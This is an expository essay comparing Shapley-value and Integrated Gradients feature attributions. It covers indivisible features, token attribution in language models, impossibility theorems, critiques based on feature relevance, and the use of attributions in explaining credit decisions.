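Step 2 is ambiguous. A feature may be continuous in the sense that the model accepts values between the baseline and the explicand, or in the sense that those values describe something that could exist. A spreadsheet, for example, accepts 10.5 as the number of players on a team, though no team can have half a player. Sundararajan and Najmi write that deep learning involves only continuous features, because networks often turn even categories into lists of numbers called embeddings. That is true in the first sense, but the argument depends on the second.

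### Flags, categories and counts

A yes/no flag, such as a past default, is the clearest case of an indivisible feature. A neural network will return a score for an applicant with half a default, but no such applicant exists. If d and g are two flags, the models dg and dg² give the same output for every possible applicant. But IG attributes ½ to each flag for dg, and ⅓ to d and ⅔ to g for dg². BShap attributes ½ to each flag for both models. The hiring models from Merrick and Taly use only such flags, so they are atomic games.

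Categories with more than two values are also indivisible, but the players may not be the columns in the data. Programs often use one-hot encoding, which stores a category as one yes/no column for each value. Suppose the baseline is a homeowner and the applicant is a renter. The "owns" column changes from 1 to 0 and the "rents" column from 0 to 1. If each column is a player, BShap runs the model on someone who does both and on someone who does neither. IG runs it on someone who half owns and half rents. Treating the whole category as a single player in BShap avoids all these impossible inputs.

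The way a category groups people also affects its attribution. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes an experiment that kept one value of race separate, merged the others, and trained a new classifier on the result. The average SHAP value of race fell in every version. When the two groups were white people and everyone else, the average fell only slightly, but race was the most important feature for far fewer people. Because the experiment retrained the classifier, part of the change may come from the classifier rather than the explanation method. The experiment still shows that an auditor needs to know how the data define a category before interpreting its share of the attribution.

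A count falls between the two classical theories because someone can have one or two late payments but not one and a half. Suppose a lender subtracts 10p² points from the score of any applicant with a past default, where p is the number of late payments. If the baseline has no default and no late payments, an applicant with a default and three late payments loses 90 points relative to the baseline.

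| Players | Late payments | Default |
|---|---|---|
| The two features | 45 | 45 |
| Each late payment, and the default | 55 | 35 |
| Infinitely small parts of both features (IG) | 60 | 30 |

The middle row uses exactly the values that the count can take. It is also an atomic game with four players, so Shapley's theorem applies exactly. But the symmetry axiom now requires comparing a single late payment with a default, which a lender might not want.

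A count can also have several equally good definitions. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, consider a model that uses the number of payments less than three months late, the number more than three months late, and a third feature. The lender could instead replace the first count with the total number of late payments. The borrower in their example has 40 payments more than three months late and no other late payments. BShap attributes about ½ of the output to the two payment features together under the first definition and about ⅔ under the second, although the model's predictions are the same. IG gives the pair about 0.8 both times, because the straight line it integrates along stays straight when one feature becomes a sum of others. Treating the features as divisible gives the more stable answer here, even though late payments come only in whole numbers.

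### Income, pixels and curves

Income fits step 2 well. Real applicants earn almost every dollar amount between $30,000 and $50,000, and the model's output for them is part of how it treats income. If a score drops sharply at $31,000, someone who wants to understand the model has good reason to care.

A pixel's brightness is also divisible, since a photograph can be darker or lighter. An image can be divided by area too, because the pixels depend on the camera's resolution. Doubling the resolution in both directions replaces each pixel with four. XRAI, a method that Sarpong and Commey describe, groups pixels into regions, adds up the IG shares in each region and divides the sum by the region's area. The resulting scores are easier to read than scores for individual pixels, but they no longer add up to the change in the model's output.

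Dividing an image into regions creates many players, none of which has to be partly present. In *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value*, Delicado and Pachón-García (2024) extend this to infinitely many players. They explain models that predict a number from a whole curve, such as a year's temperature record. Their players are the points of the curve, and each can be wholly present or wholly absent. In IG, by contrast, the infinitely many players come from dividing up the change in each feature's value. A variable with a continuum of values is not necessarily a continuum of players, though Ward and colleagues infer a non-atomic game directly from continuous variables. The temperature on a single day can take any value, and a modeller may still want that day to be one player.

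### Words in a language model

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model computes with these embeddings, which can vary continuously, even though a token, like a player in a game, seems indivisible.

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, tested how models handle partial tokens. Without retraining the models, they changed the calculations so that each token had an adjustable duration. They gave Meta's Llama 3 a sentence with the word "apple" repeated four times and asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned. As they shortened the durations of the "apple" tokens, the most likely answer fell from 4 through 3 and 2 to 1. Across 200 similar counting tasks, they found on average 190% more distinct answers than they would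 expect if the model could treat tokens only as whole units.

They also blended embeddings, which is closer to what IG does. When they asked Llama 3 whether a mixture of "apples" and "bananas" is red, its answer shifted smoothly from yes to no as the share of bananas rose. When they asked for the fruit's most common colour, its answer for mixtures in the middle of the range was green.

So a model can respond to part of a token in an orderly way, which makes the objection that half a player is nonsense somewhat weaker for language models. But the green fruit also shows the risk in following a straight line between embeddings. The line from apples to bananas passes through a region with a property that the model assigns to neither. IG would include effects from that region, even though a user who wants to know which words in a prompt led to an answer has typed only whole words.

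Several recent methods treat words or tokens as indivisible players. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies BShap to financial text and defends it with axioms, while acknowledging that it takes a lot of computation. Even 30 players have more than a billion combinations. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling them by calculating exact Shapley values with a nearest-neighbour model, which compares stored pieces of text. The values are exact for the nearest-neighbour game, but how well they explain the language model depends on how closely the two models agree.

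Even with indivisible players, Shapley's theorem applies only if the game gives each group a fixed number. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that language models usually choose their words partly at random. Running a model twice on the same part of a prompt can give two different outputs, so a group has no single value unless the user averages many runs or turns the randomness off. They show that whether Shapley's principles hold depends on how a program handles this randomness.

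Researchers who use IG on text have to choose a baseline to represent an absent word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares three: a mask symbol, the padding that fills unused space, and the average embedding. It also covers two variants of IG. Discretized IG bends the path between embeddings because points on a straight line don't represent real text. Sequential IG masks one word at a time and leaves the others in place. The word's total share is then the difference in the model's output with and without it, whichever path the calculation follows. This treats the word as a whole as either present or absent, and the words' shares need not add up to any particular total.

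*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that IG suits diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked words. For these models, a mask means no information at that position, whereas models that generate one word at a time have no trained equivalent. The paper concludes that the straight line from mask to word runs through states on which the model was trained. But training covers only the two ends of that line, not the blends in between. The training inputs have some words masked and the rest intact. BShap uses these same inputs when the baseline is a mask, so its edge paths stop only at points familiar from training, unlike IG's straight line.

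*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both half words and missing words by measuring how far a very small change in a token's embedding could move the model's prediction. Two of its three measures beat established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 comparisons on tests that remove tokens. The scores don't divide up a total, so they don't depend on any of the uniqueness theorems.

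### Two features from one source

Lenders often use the ratio of debt to income alongside debt and income themselves. Neither BShap nor IG respects the arithmetic that connects them.

| Input to the model | Income | Debt | Ratio in the data | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $50,000 | $5,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Applicant | $30,000 | $20,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Only income switched (BShap) | $30,000 | $5,000 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
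| Halfway along the line (IG) | $40,000 | $12,500 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The last two rows describe people who can't exist. All three numbers are continuous, so the problem doesn't depend on whether features are divisible. Fixing it means making income and debt the players and recalculating the ratio whenever either changes. Both methods then use only consistent inputs, but that doesn't settle which one to use.

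In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen and colleagues show that using ratios as features can change the shares even without such contradictions. Their model predicts bankruptcy from a company's assets, retained earnings and sales. Replacing earnings with the ratio of earnings to assets leaves the predictions unchanged, but lowers the combined share of the two related features from 0.66 to 0.50 under BShap and from 0.58 to 0.49 under IG. They recommend treating related features as one player, which always switches as a whole. Its share then stays the same however the company records the information. This argument for all-or-nothing changes doesn't depend on whether assets or earnings come in fractions.

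### Divisible features and indivisible questions

Whether an explanation should account for partial changes in a feature depends on what the person wants explained. Step 4 of the argument assumes that it should whenever the feature can change partially. In an example from Merrick and Taly, a student who gets a B+ wants to know what separates their essay from those that got an A−. Similarly, a rejected applicant who earns $30,000 may ask why another applicant, who earns $50,000, succeeded. Income can take values in between, but this comparison involves only those two.

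All-or-nothing changes therefore have a special role even when features are continuous, whenever someone is comparing two particular cases and wants to know what would happen if one had the other's income. But BShap isn't necessarily the right method for every such comparison, because IG also explains the difference between two inputs. Choosing the two inputs doesn't determine how to divide effects that arise only when several features change together. An applicant could reasonably want that division to reflect an abrupt change in the model's output at $31,000.

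Other questions are about a change that actually happened. Suppose that, in the loan example, a borrower's debt rose from $5,000 to $20,000 and their income fell a year later from $50,000 to $30,000. The score fell by 50 points when the debt rose and by another 100 when the income fell. BShap would instead attribute 70 points to debt and 80 to income, and IG would attribute about 77 and 73. If the borrower asks how the score fell, the actual history is a better guide than either method, even though debt and income are both divisible.

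Ward and colleagues similarly suggest that, when the history is unknown, one could estimate how likely each small change is and follow the most probable route from baseline to explicand. In their view, using the straight line means assuming that changes in all directions are equally likely, and using interventional Shapley means assuming that features change one at a time and completely. They conclude that interventional Shapley is right if such a complete change is meaningful for the problem, and that the Aumann-Shapley method is right if a straight-line change is. This position is more defensible than step 5 because it bases the choice on the question being asked rather than on whether a column contains decimals.

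### The experiment with background points

When neither kind of change has a clear meaning, Ward and colleagues recommend the straight line because it stays closer to the data. They tested this on an artificial problem with two features.

They drew 300 points from each of two bell-shaped clouds, centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The clouds were twice as long along the diagonal as across it, so the two features were strongly correlated. A formula gave each point's probability of belonging to one of two classes, and the more likely class changed about midway between the clouds. They trained a classifier of extremely randomized trees on these 600 points, then explained its output for 20 points on the diagonal, using all 600 points as baselines.

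Next they retrained the classifier with 25, 100 and finally 200 added points scattered evenly over a wider area. The baselines remained the original 600. The table shows how much more credit feature 1 received than feature 2 at the points where the gap was largest.

| Background points | Interventional Shapley | GIG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about equal | about equal |
| 25 | feature 1 ahead | feature 1 ahead by less |
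| 100 | more than 2 times | little change |
| 200 | up to 6 times | still fairly stable |

Ward and colleagues explain the difference by where the paths go. The edge paths between the centres of the two clouds pass through (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the spreads they chose, the original data are about 500 times denser at the midpoint of the straight line than at either corner. The classifier has little data at the corners, so a few background points can change its output there a great deal. On this reading, interventional Shapley is less reliable because it depends on the parts of the model least supported by data.

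The formula for the classes supports a different reading. It makes the probability of the second class almost exactly 0 at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and almost exactly 1 at (1, 0) and (1, 1). At these corners, only feature 1 affects the probability, so BShap applied to the true probabilities gives it all the credit. Near the middle of the diagonal, however, the boundary between the classes slopes so that both features matter about equally, and IG applied to the same probabilities gives each about half the credit.

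So the ratio grew because the classifier learned from the background points what happens at the corners, which moved interventional Shapley from equal shares towards the shares that the true probabilities require. Ward and colleagues attribute the initial equal shares to the way decision trees fill in areas without data, which amounts to guessing. GIG stayed stable because the classifier had already learned the diagonal. The four classifiers were different models, and each method correctly reflected the changes between them along its own paths.

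That stability is also a drawback, because GIG would give much the same explanation whether or not the classifier relied on feature 1 alone for unusual people, such as someone with a high value of feature 1 and a low value of feature 2. An auditor who cares about those people would want to know whether it did.

Thin data is still a serious concern. Someone with only the first 600 points would get equal shares from interventional Shapley, with no sign that those shares rested on guesswork. Ward and colleagues also expect the shares to depend heavily on which 25 background points are drawn. But they present only one sample of each size, so the experiment doesn't measure how large that effect is.

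The test is also small, with two features and one type of classifier, and Ward and colleagues chose the class formula to highlight the difference between the paths. Both the data and the points being explained lie along a diagonal, the arrangement that best suits a straight-line path. Ward and colleagues note that if the features were independent and evenly spread, the two methods would give similar results when averaged over the whole population.

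### Paths that leave the data

Sparse data can mislead people in ways this experiment doesn't show. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical image classifier that tends to answer "dog" when many random pixels are black. Interventional Shapley with a black baseline runs the classifier on such images, so its explanation of a real dog picture could depend heavily on how the classifier handles the black pixels.

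Someone could exploit this deliberately. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work on models that relied only on a sensitive feature, such as race, for every realistic input. The researchers made that feature's Shapley shares disappear by changing how the models behaved on unrealistic inputs. On the rival reading of the Ward experiment, the shares still correctly describe the altered model's corner values, but an auditor cannot learn from those values how the model treats actual people.

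One response is to evaluate the model only on realistic inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) proposes doing this either by learning to fill in absent features plausibly or by learning the worth of each group directly. Both methods return to the conditional lift, which tends to credit features the model ignores.

A straight line from baseline to explicand avoids unrealistic inputs only where the data fill the space between them. If the data form a crescent, the line from one tip to the other crosses empty space. With a black baseline, IG evaluates the model on dimmed photographs, which may also be unrealistic inputs for a classifier trained on well-lit pictures. Anyone who can tamper with a model's behavior on unrealistic inputs could also do so along such a line.

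Sarpong and Commey say the straight line is mathematically convenient but may match the data poorly. *FRInGe* (2026) surveys methods that replace it. Guided IG first moves the features with small partial derivatives, to avoid stretches where the gradient is noisy. Blur IG starts from a blurred picture and gradually sharpens it. Manifold IG uses a generative model, a network that produces realistic examples, to learn the shape of the data, then follows the shortest route within that shape.

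These methods abandon the straight line because of the same concern that led Ward and colleagues to recommend it. They also lose some of the line's advantages. Guided IG's shares still add up to the change in the output, but the method no longer guarantees symmetry, as Sarpong and Commey note. Manifold IG needs a second model to define its path, as Salek and Enguehard point out when comparing it with their own method. Two generative models that fit the same photographs equally well could define different paths, which would give the same prediction two explanations.

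## What the axioms guarantee to someone who relies on an explanation

Suppose a lender has chosen the players, the lift and the baseline, and Shapley's theorem applies exactly to the resulting game. The applicant who scored 540 receives shares of 80 points for income, 70 for debt and 10 for age. The theorem singles out the rule that produces these shares, but it doesn't guarantee that the applicant can use them to decide what to do next.

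If the pass mark is 625, the applicant might add each share back to 540 to see which change would be enough.

| Change to the application | 540 plus the BShap share | 540 plus the IG share | Score the model would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to $50,000 | 620 | 613 | 640 |
| Debt falls to $5,000 | 610 | 617 | 630 |
| Age becomes 45 | 550 | 550 | 550 |

Either of the first two changes would be enough on its own, but the shares make it look as though neither is. Fixing either problem recovers all 40 of the joint points, which the attributions split between the two. Made one at a time, the three changes are worth 100, 90 and 10 points. These add up to 200, more than the total efficiency allows, so no attribution that satisfies it could assign all three values. The lender could find them by running the model three times, without an attribution method.

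### Why the numbers suit additive models

The problem disappears when features don't interact. Kumar and colleagues show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley share is its coefficient times the distance between its value and its average. A reader can therefore correctly interpret the share as the effect of moving that feature to its average.

They argue that the numbers are much less informative for other models. For example, if a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, the input (10, 0.1) gives an output of 1, and each feature gets ½. Each would also get ½ at (0.1, 10), or at any other point where the product is 1. But at (10, 0.1), raising the second feature by 0.1 adds 1 to the output, while raising the first by 0.1 adds only 0.01.

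Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to linearity, the axiom that lets Shapley's proof add up simple games. They quote two game theorists who found it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and dummy), because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. Linearity does rule out always splitting credit equally among the features that matter, which would completely hide a linear model's coefficients, but credit for the product is still split equally.

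The objection to the additivity axiom is weaker for models than for games in general. A forest of decision trees is a sum or average of models, and a lender can reasonably want the forest's attributions to be the same sum or average of the trees' attributions. Splitting a product's value equally between its features misleads only people who use the split to predict the effect of small changes, not people who want to know which features were necessary.

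An attribution can mislead in this way even when the model has only one feature. Kumar and colleagues give the example of 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0 and a person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's share is 2. That output is the highest the model can give, but the person might conclude from the share that a higher x would raise it. With one feature, efficiency alone fixes the share, so linearity isn't the cause.

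They also question whether people want causal credit divided into fractions. Some beetles grow longer wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the philosopher Peter Lipton's account of explanation favours temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. If a cause counts as absent when the temperature is wrong or the mutation is missing, the Shapley value gives temperature ⅔ and each mutation ⅙. Those are the only shares that satisfy the axioms, but readers can't use them to tell a necessary cause from a replaceable one unless they know how to interpret the fractions.

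### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this kind of example. Its theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Complete means the same as efficient. Linear has a weaker meaning than usual and requires only that, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and IG have both properties.

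The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within some range around its current value. The user has two possible behaviours in mind, such as rising and falling. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can take values on both sides of the range, and at least some of the baselines lie outside the range but within the values the feature can take.
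- The class of possible models is rich enough. For each of the two behaviours, it must include the models that behave that way within the range, whatever the other features are, and that consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition if the behaviours themselves are piecewise linear.

Under these conditions, no test that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues measure a test by its chance of a correct answer on the least favourable model for each of the two behaviours. They prove that these two chances never add up to more than 1, which is the total for a coin toss (½ for each behaviour).

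The proof uses models that depend on one feature. Suppose two lenders' models use only income, and both give a score of 540 at $30,000 and 700 at $50,000. The score rises steadily with income in one model, but in the other it falls between $28,000 and $32,000 before rising again. With a baseline of $50,000, any complete method attributes the same 160-point difference to income in both models. An applicant earning $30,000 who learns that low income lowered their score by 160 points can't tell whether earning $1,000 more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, however a model behaves in the range around the applicant's income, one can always change it outside that range to produce any desired attribution.

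This worst-case result shows that a user who knows nothing more about the model has no guarantee. Attributions of real models may still carry information. The result also doesn't cover every question. If the applicant asks about a change in income all the way to $50,000, the only baseline, the range includes the baseline and the first condition fails. For a model that uses only income, the share answers that question exactly.

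Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average case. They take models of the form axⁿ − x, draw a at random from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at x = 1. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. This is true if the baselines average zero, a condition they omit. Without it, the signs can disagree much less often, such as about 2% of the time when n = 2 and the only baseline is 0.8.

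### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on real data from five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 test cases per network. For each feature, they asked whether raising it would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. The changes covered up to 10% of the feature's range in each direction.

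SHAP and IG did about as well as guessing in almost all of the experiments. On tabular data, simple gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model around the input being explained, sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing.

The question about direction put SHAP and IG at an unnecessary disadvantage, because the test took a positive share as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. If a model's output rises with income, an applicant whose income is below the baseline gets a negative share for it, even though raising that income would raise the output. The test can therefore fail even on a linear model, whenever a feature is below its baseline. Consistent with this, IG generally did better when the baseline set every feature to its minimum, so that no feature could be below it, than when the baseline was the average. The theorem doesn't have this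 weakness, because it allows the user to interpret the attribution in any way, with full knowledge of the explicand and the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, which can take many runs. Their example tests whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an image model. Detecting a 1% change in the output with more than 90% reliability takes about 20,000 runs, even if the output can't change faster than the pixels do. Answering a loan applicant's question about one specific change takes a single run.

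### What would make an explanation informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what someone can learn about a model from an explanation. They start with all the models that fit the known prediction, then keep only those that would have produced that explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining models form a less complex class, meaning one less able to fit random noise.

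By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about trees of small depth. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how simple or robust a model is, or provide explanations that hold across a region around the input being explained. But their standard is demanding. The applicant's run at $50,000 answers a useful question about one model, even if it barely narrows the range of models that could have produced that result.

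*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains an impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that assign credit to groups of features. These results support treating related features as one player, but the lender still has to decide which features belong together.

### Credit for features that cannot change the outcome

A separate line of criticism began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which describes functions whose exact Shapley values give more credit to an irrelevant feature than to a relevant one. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define relevance using logic. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that, when held at the explicand's values, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take.

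Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the explicand (1, 1), holding x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. But if all four inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. Because the features are independent, the conditional and interventional lifts are identical, and switching between them doesn't change these values.

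The average share for x₁ is zero because its shares for the individual baselines cancel. It gets −0.5 compared with (0, 1), 0.5 compared with (0, 0), and zero compared with the other two. Merrick and Taly found the same kind of cancellation for the hour of the day in their bicycle model. x₂ gets 1 compared with (0, 0) and zero otherwise. x₂ isn't a dummy, because it changes the output whenever x₁ is 0, so the example doesn't violate any axiom.

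Such examples also occur in models with many features and in models with real-valued features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no function for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model of two real-valued features in which the relevant feature gets a Shapley value of 0 and the irrelevant one gets ½.

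A defender of Shapley values can reply that relevance and credit are different measures and need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) anticipate this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction. In their view, a feature that can't help to keep or change the outcome should get no credit.

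That is persuasive for an applicant who wants another outcome, but less so for someone who asks why a prediction differs from a typical one, since x₂ does affect the output for half of the possible inputs. Relevance is also yes-or-no, so a feature that moves the score by 100 points counts the same as one that moves it by one.

The critics still accept the Shapley value. Létoffé and colleagues propose applying Shapley's formula to a different game, in which a group of features is worth 1 if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the table above, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Shapley's theorem applies to this game just as it does to the old one, so the dispute is only about the lift.

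Their game has its own drawbacks. Suppose each feature in the loan example can take only the applicant's value or the baseline's. If the lender explains the exact score of 540, all three features are needed to guarantee it, so income, debt and age get ⅓ each. Age then gets as much credit as income, although it takes off only 10 points. If the lender explains the rejection, with a pass mark of 625, income and debt together are enough to guarantee it, so they get ½ each and age gets nothing. This second answer is sensible, but in both cases the shares no longer divide the 160 points.

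Létoffé and colleagues compared the two games on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They scored the overlap between the two games' top five features from 0 to 1, giving the highest ranks the most weight. The average overlap was 0 for the digits and between 0.05 and 0.84 for the tabular datasets. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" is too strong for the iris dataset, which has only four features and an average overlap of 0.84. A low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better, because the two games measure different things.

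They also argue that researchers should reassess the most significant findings based on SHAP. Their examples prove that misleading rankings exist, but don't show how often such rankings would have changed a published conclusion.

### How people read attributions

Several studies suggest that people trust these tools more than they understand them. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Kaur and colleagues, who observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197. Many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

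Passi and Jackson describe a meeting from their fieldwork with a corporate data science team. Managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuitions. When some features looked odd, a data scientist told the managers that models use "a lot of complex math" and may find things people don't understand. If odd features can be explained this way while expected ones are taken as confirmation, any ranking can count in a model's favour.

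Better information doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether a prediction was correct. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a transparent model with few features predicted its output more accurately but were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. That experiment didn't test Shapley values, so it is only indirect evidence here. Neither study separated the effect of the axioms on people's trust from the effect of a convincing chart.

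Users who try a second attribution method often get a different explanation. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is about what a user can infer from an attribution and would hold even if everyone used the same method, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that such disagreement is unavoidable.

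Before concluding that two methods disagree, users should check that both explain the same output, with the same features, lift and baseline, and that sampling error is small. Many apparent disagreements come from comparing explanations of different things. IG and BShap can still differ after these checks because they divide interactions differently.

Retraining the model can also change the explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models disagree about which of two features matters more. The proof has been verified in the proof checker Lean. Suppose income and savings are so closely correlated that one retrained model relies on income and another on savings. A ranking that stays the same and always puts one above the other must be wrong about one of the models. Reporting a tie avoids the contradiction.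 A lender that gives the top-ranked feature as the main reason for a rejection could therefore give different reasons after a routine update, even if its decisions hardly change.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require any one method for selecting those reasons, but it gives two acceptable methods for lenders that use scoring systems. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants.

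These two methods differ only in the baseline. They suit a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. On such a scorecard, interventional Shapley produces exactly the same ranking as the commentary's method if it uses that method's comparison group as its baselines. IG averaged over those baselines does too, wherever it is defined. The commentary's examples therefore don't favour interventional Shapley or IG over the other, and they don't show how to divide joint effects in a more complex model.

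In the loan example, that division determines which reason comes first. BShap puts income first, but IG puts debt first if the joint term is 40ab². The choice of method would therefore change a notice that gives only the leading reason, but would make little difference to one that lists both.

The commentary is stricter about which factors can appear, since the reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually scored. The conditional lift can fail this requirement because it can give a large share to a feature that the model ignores. The dummy axiom for the model therefore has a clear legal use, but it doesn't distinguish IG from BShap, since both satisfy it.

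Merrick and Taly mention researchers who speculate that the Shapley value may be the only method that complies with the "right to an explanation" in the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Efficiency gives this claim some support, since a complete account leaves no part of the score unexplained, but IG is efficient too.

The claim also leaves out the choice of lift, which changed the Shapley values in Merrick and Taly's hiring example. A court that required a Shapley value would still have to decide which game the lender should have used.

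Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that explanations of single predictions, in their current form, would be adequate under the newer right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. This is a judgement about what lawmakers wanted and doesn't follow from the paper's theorems. The theorems do show that a lender can't defend an explanation of a complex model just by pointing out that the method is well known.

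### What to state alongside an attribution

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. The first five items specify the calculation by naming the model and the output being explained, the features and any grouping, the baseline, the lift, and the path or sampling scheme. The other five cover the axioms the method satisfies, approximation error, checks that the attribution depends on what the model has learned, measures of accuracy and stability, and known weaknesses in the study's setting.

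For the loan example, most of the calculation fits in a short table. The last column assumes the formula with the joint term 40ab².

| What to state | The lender's choice | Effect of another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Output | the score of 540 | the probability of default can give different relative shares |
| Players | income, debt and age, each as a whole | grouping features can change their combined share |
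| Baseline | $50,000, $5,000 and age 45 | with the applicant's own age, age gets 0 |
| Lift | absent features take the baseline's values | the conditional lift can credit unused features |
| Path | one feature at a time, averaged over all orders | the straight line gives 73.3, 76.7 and 10 |
| Scale | does not matter for BShap | IG with the logarithm of debt gives 69.3, 80.7 and 10 |

Sarpong and Commey's list omits the last row. They ask authors to report how they scaled or clipped the attributions for display, but not whether the model's inputs were in dollars or log dollars. For IG, the choice between dollars and log dollars can matter as much as the choice of path.

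The worked example of a credit model explains a tree ensemble with 14 features, using 1,000 baselines from the training data. It states that there is no sampling error because the algorithm is exact, but the algorithm is exact only for those 1,000 baselines. If the training set is larger, another 1,000 would give somewhat different shares, so the lender should also report how much the shares vary between samples.

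A complete checklist would let another analyst reproduce the division into 80, 70 and 10. The applicant would still need to know that the pass mark is 625, and that the score would be 640 with the higher income alone or 630 with the lower debt alone.
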